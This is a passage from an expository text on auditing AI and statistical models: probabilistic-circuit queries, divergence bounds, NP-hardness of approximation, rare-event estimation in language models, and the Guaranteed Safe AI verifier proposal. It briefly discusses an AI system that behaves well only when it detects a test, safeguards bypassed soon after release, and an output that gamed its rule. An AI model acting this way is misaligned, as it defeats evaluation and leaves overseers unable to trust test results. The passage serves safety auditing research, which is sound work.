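If the operation is intractable, a guaranteed range may still be possible. Sidheekh and Natarajan (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Probabilistic Circuits via Voronoi Tessellations*, study circuits whose sum nodes choose a child according to which of several centre points is nearest to the input. This makes a circuit more expressive, but the regions around the centres have slanted borders, so whether a case lies inside a region depends on several variables together, and the integral no longer splits at the product nodes. They therefore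 put one box inside each region and another around it. Integrals over the boxes do split by variable, and they give the lower and upper ends of the range.

For example, take two variables spread evenly between 0 and 1, with centres at (0.25, 0.25) and (0.75, 0.75). The first centre's region is the triangle where the two values add to at most 1, so its probability is 0.5. The inner box gives a lower bound of 0.25 and the outer box gives an upper bound of 1. These bounds are valid but too far apart for most audits. Sidheekh and Natarajan can also restore exact answers by choosing regions that divide along the circuit's splits, but this limits the shapes available.

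### How close the distribution has to be

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Leland and Choi (2025), in *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Probabilistic Circuits*, relate it to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average over real cases of log(real probability / model probability). Learning by maximum likelihood minimises this divergence. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and

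largest error in any event's probability ≤ √(divergence / 2)

A divergence of 0.02 nats allows an error of up to 0.1 in a probability. If the model gives an approval rate of 0.62, the real rate is between 0.52 and 0.72, which may be good enough for some purposes. If the model gives a catastrophic event a probability of one in a million, we can only conclude that the real probability is below about 0.1.

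For small probabilities, there is a sharper bound. Sorting all cases into "event" and "no event" can't increase the divergence, so the divergence between these two-way splits is also at most 0.02. This means the real probability is at most 0.0029, which is still 2,900 times the model's figure of one in a million. To guarantee that the model's figure is right to within 10%, the divergence would have to be below about five billionths of a nat.

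Conditional probabilities can have larger errors. If every event's probability is right to within ε, a probability conditional on being in a group is right to within ε divided by the group's share of the population. If ε = 0.01, the approval rate for a group that makes up 5% of applicants can be off by up to 0.2.

An auditor can estimate the divergence between a language model and its copy, because both give the probability of any complete text, but the results are unlikely to be reassuring. The hybrid copy of GPT-2 Large had about 10% lower perplexity than the standard copy, or about 0.1 nats per token. Over 20 tokens, this puts the standard copy at least 2 nats away from the language model. The square-root bound is then at least 1, which rules nothing out.

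Nobody knows the real distribution of data about people. Held-out records can show which of two models fits better, but not how far the better one is from that distribution. The test of the hidden fair label is an exception because its data came from a known circuit. The learned circuit's average log-likelihood was 0.047 nats below the true circuit's, which allows errors of up to about 0.15 in the learned circuit's probabilities.

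These are worst cases, and the error for a particular event is usually much smaller. But the bound depends only on the overall fit, so an auditor who wants a tighter guarantee has to check the event itself, as with the simple averages that revealed the insurance circuits' reversed gender gap.

### Accepting a rough model doesn't remove the hardness

Leland and Choi prove that building a small circuit to approximate a distribution is NP-hard in general, for any allowed total variation distance up to 1/4. The proof applies to all classes of models with tractable marginals, not only to circuits.

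The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether any assignment makes a logical formula true. It adds a binary variable Y and defines a uniform distribution over every solution of the formula combined with Y=1, plus one fixed assignment combined with Y=0. If the formula has no solution, P(Y=1) is 0. If it has m solutions, P(Y=1) is m / (m + 1), which is at least 1/2. Any model within 1/4 of this distribution therefore gives Y=1 a probability below 1/4 if there is no solution and above 1/4 if there is at least one. A single marginal query would show whether the formula has a solution, so an efficient way to build such models would solve every problem in NP efficiently.

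They also show that a small total variation distance doesn't guarantee accurate probabilities for rare events. A model that gets every marginal right to within a factor of 1 + ε has a total variation distance of at most ε/2, but a model with an arbitrarily small distance can still be wrong by any factor about some marginal.

Determinism makes the most probable completion tractable, but it can require a much larger circuit. Leland and Choi construct distributions over n² yes-or-no variables that have a decomposable circuit of size about n². Every deterministic and decomposable circuit that comes within about 1/16 of these distributions has size exponential in n. An auditor who needs determinism therefore can't always get a small circuit by accepting a small error.

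All of this describes the hardest distributions, and the ones auditors meet may be much easier. But a tool that turns any model into a circuit can't guarantee both a small circuit and a good fit, so someone has to measure the fit each time.

### Questions that a few passes answer

Many ordinary audit questions can be written directly as queries. A few passes through the loan circuit gave the gap in approval rates between the groups, the average credit limit for applicants who left income blank, and how often the bank follows its stated rule. One more marginal query shows that 14.4% of all applicants have a steady income but don't get a loan.

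A rate of harm fits this pattern if someone can apply the definition of the harm to each case. Multiplying the rate by the amount of use gives the expected number of failures. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a failure that occurs in one in a million messages would happen about 2,500 times a day. The rate must be an average over the messages people actually send, which can be far from the rate for one test prompt.

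### Questions that need a search

An auditor looking for the worst subgroup, the worst input or the most probable failure has to find the maximum over a huge number of queries. Even when each query is exact and fast, the search can take years, as with the credit data and its 23 billion possible discrimination patterns.

The most probable failure is often hard to compute. Suppose a regulator wants the most common profile of refused applicants in terms of 20 yes-or-no features, whatever their other features. One pass through the circuit gives the probability of one profile, but there are about a million profiles. This query, known as marginal MAP, stays hard even on deterministic circuits. Choi, Friedman and Van den Broeck (2022) note in *Solving Marginal MAP Exactly by Probabilistic Circuit Transformations* that approximating it is hard too.

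Their solver shrinks the circuit until the answer is easy to read off. For each edge, it computes an upper bound on the probability of any profile that uses that edge. If a known profile is already more probable, the solver deletes the edge because it can't be part of the answer. In their example, the root has two children. The right child has weight 0.4 and no profile can score above 0.84 in it, so any profile that uses the right child has a probability of at most 0.4 × 0.84 = 0.336. Once the solver has found a profile with a probability above 0.336, it can delete the right half of the circuit. On real data sets, the method solved more cases than existing solvers and ran faster.

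A search also tends to find the model's mistakes, because the highest of many estimates is often too high. The possible error is largest for small groups, where extreme scores also tend to occur. In the naive Bayes model of the COMPAS data, the pattern with the highest discrimination score covered 0.02% of people. If an auditor treated that score as a fact about courts and not just about the model, guaranteeing each conditional probability to within 0.1 would require a total variation distance below 0.00002 between the model and the real distribution. A worst case from a learned circuit is best used to decide which real records to check.

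### Questions that no query answers

Some questions cannot be put as exact queries because the circuit has no variable for them. Nobody records whether an AI system intends to deceive, so a circuit learned from records of its behaviour has no variable for that intent. A designer could add a hidden variable called "deceptive", and the circuit would compute its probability exactly. But as with the hidden fair label, the result would come largely from the designer's assumptions.

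A question about behaviour is easier to define than one about intentions. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) discusses a system that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test. It suggests estimating how often the system would do something catastrophic on inputs drawn from a distribution wide enough to give some probability to anything the system could meet in use. The definition of catastrophe would have to exclude anything the system could do by accident. This turns a question about deception into one about a rare event, but a copy trained on the system's outputs in tests would not help, because it would learn the good behaviour and give the bad behaviour a low probability.

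The loan circuit can't condition on a rise in interest rates because it has no variable for them. If the circuit has the variables but some combination of their values never occurred in the data, it still returns a number, but only by extrapolating.

Open-ended consequences are hard to define. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A rule against only the advice the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. A measurable substitute for harm may be accurate in normal use but become inaccurate once a system optimises against it. The steered maths answer that satisfied its rule with nonsense was a mild case of this.

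Queries can compute the exact effects of each cutoff, but they can't determine which level of risk is acceptable. If the bank knows every applicant's group and income and uses a cutoff of 0.5, it approves everyone in group 0 and 49.6% of group 1. Raising the cutoff to 0.6 lowers group 0's approval rate to 68.9% and leaves group 1's unchanged. The gap falls from 50 percentage points to 19, but 16.8% of all applicants lose a loan and no one in group 1 gains one.

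### Guarantees relative to a world model

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a much more ambitious use of the same kind of calculation. They would pair a "guaranteed safe" AI system with a world model that describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification that defines acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves or bounds how likely the system is to meet the specification in the world model. They argue that testing alone can't give such a bound, because testers can miss serious failures. For example, OpenAI and others evaluated ChatGPT over several months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

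"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades verifiers, specifications and world models by how much safety each would provide. An exact query meets the standard for level 9 of 10 for verifiers, which is a sound bound on the probability of failure. Drone rules that rely on neural networks for some facts resemble level 4 of 7 for specifications, which is logic with learned parts. A circuit learned from data that no expert has reviewed is close to level 1 of 5 for world models, a trained black-box simulator, and the strong verifier doesn't make up for that weakness.

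Model error builds up over time. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is safe in the model is safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is only about 0.37.

Critics have focused on the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson points out that the guarantee for NASA's Perseverance lander covered its software but not the landing on Mars. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", since someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time working out the specific threats.

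*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by one of the proposal's co-authors, accepts that the guarantees concern a model, but argues that a model can be correct without being precise, for example by stating only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. The credal circuits work this way, since they turn ranges for the weights into a range for the answer. The paper also recommends a monitor that compares new observations with the model's predictions and switches to a cautious backup when they disagree. Circuits suit this because they can compute the probability of each new observation, even an incomplete one.

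The reply is convincing where a range can be both safe and narrow. Measurements can provide such a range for an engineered part such as a battery, but human behaviour is much harder to bound this way. Even in the small car insurance network, allowing for customers who adapt raised the bound on wrong low-cost predictions more than fivefold. A model that allowed for everything people might do with a chatbot's advice would probably give a bound close to 1.

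*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this approach as a priority and describes such world models as hard to build. The main public programme on the approach, Safeguarded AI, has also changed course. ARIA, a British research funding agency, started it to show that advanced AI could work under mathematical guarantees and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper". In May 2026, programme director Nora Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised models to tools for writing and checking proofs because general AI models had improved faster than expected.

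The programme now starts with cybersecurity. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proving, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to read carefully. Ammann also thinks the people affected should deliberate on what risk is acceptable, and asks how a regulator can know that a proof concerns the system in use. An auditor who receives a circuit from a bank has the same problem of knowing whether it matches the system the bank uses.

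### Estimating rare outputs on the network itself

The alternative to a tractable model is to estimate small probabilities on the real neural network. Wu and Hilton tested this on three small transformers with one, two and four layers. They estimated the probability that a particular token would be the model's top prediction on random token sequences from eight simple distributions. They chose target tokens whose probabilities, measured with 4.3 billion random inputs, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would usually have returned zero.

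Two of the methods use importance sampling. They search for inputs that make the target token more likely, sample from those, and weight each result by how probable the input was originally. Quadratic Logit Decomposition instead records the model's activations just before the output on ordinary inputs, splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method counts how many would produce the target token. It treats the two parts as independent, as a product node does, so the estimate is inaccurate if they are not.

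Importance sampling was the most accurate, and both approaches beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton still value methods that don't search, because searching can be infeasible even when the probability is easy to estimate. For example, if a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, we can't feasibly find an input with a given hash, but we can estimate that hash's probability by treating the output as random.

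The results have two weaknesses. First, an event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, so the reference values for events this rare are uncertain by about half. Second, Wu and Hilton's error measure is undefined for an estimate of zero, so they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to known probabilities, which an auditor wouldn't have.

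Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replace the error measure with one that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the user set how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. The ranking of methods depends on that setting. Their own method, which splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones, was usually better when both kinds of error counted about equally. Quadratic Logit Decomposition tends to overestimate, and it could do better when underestimates counted much more. A method that tends to overestimate may therefore be the better choice for auditing catastrophic failures.

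These studies vary the input and always take the model's top token. Others fix the prompt and study the randomness in the model's output, which is closer to what TRACE estimates. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) change the weights of a language model until it often produces the rare event, sample from the changed model, and weight each text by its probability under the original. They tested more than 300 events on GPT-2 Small and a Gemma-2 model with 2.6 billion parameters. For events where certain tokens appear, with probabilities from 10^-7 to 10^-9, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. For GPT-2 and events below 10^-7, 128 samples were enough to get within a factor of about 16 of the truth in 95% of runs. This is rough, but accurate enough to distinguish one in a million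 from one in a billion. The main danger is that the changed model never produces some of the ways the event can happen, which makes the estimate too low.

Liu and colleagues use the original language model instead of a changed one. Their method generates many texts at once and pauses at intervals to shift effort to the promising ones. Suppose it has 100 unfinished texts, each with a weight of 0.01, and the model's internal activations suggest that two of them may become toxic. The method randomly copies from these two until it has 50, and thins out the other 98 to 50. Each group keeps its total weight, so each promising text now has a weight of 0.02 / 50 = 0.0004. If five of them turn out toxic and none of the others do, the estimate is 0.002. Plain sampling of 100 texts can't give an estimate between 0 and 0.01.

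The estimate is provably right on average however the method groups the texts. A poor grouping only makes it noisier, but a noisy estimate of a rare event is often zero. The same texts can be reused with a new definition of toxicity, whereas a model modified for the old definition may miss what the new one includes.

### When to sample and when to query

Sampling works best when the system is a large neural network that the auditor can run. The samples come from the real system, so the conditions on variables, compatible rules and a close distribution mostly no longer apply. The auditor needs only a realistic set of inputs and a judge for finished outputs. The main argument against sampling used to be that rare events need many samples. The newer methods weaken that argument considerably, although the published tests with known answers cover only small models and mostly simple events.

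Sampling is weaker at showing that something doesn't happen. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without an intervention, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a car with exactly that failure rate would quite often complete a million miles without a failure. To be 95% confident that the rate is lower, testers would need about three million miles without a failure, on roads like the ones where the car will drive.

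Exact queries work best when the audited system is itself a circuit, a decision tree or a set of rules, because the auditor doesn't have to build a copy. An auditor who has a bank's decision tree can compute its approval rate for applicants who match any partial description, however rare. A completed search can also prove that none of these rates exceeds a limit, which testing random applicants cannot do, however many are tested. If the input distribution is uncertain, the auditor can try several and see whether the conclusion changes.

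For a chatbot built on a large language model, auditors can use exact queries for the written rules of its filter and labelled samples for the facts those rules rely on.
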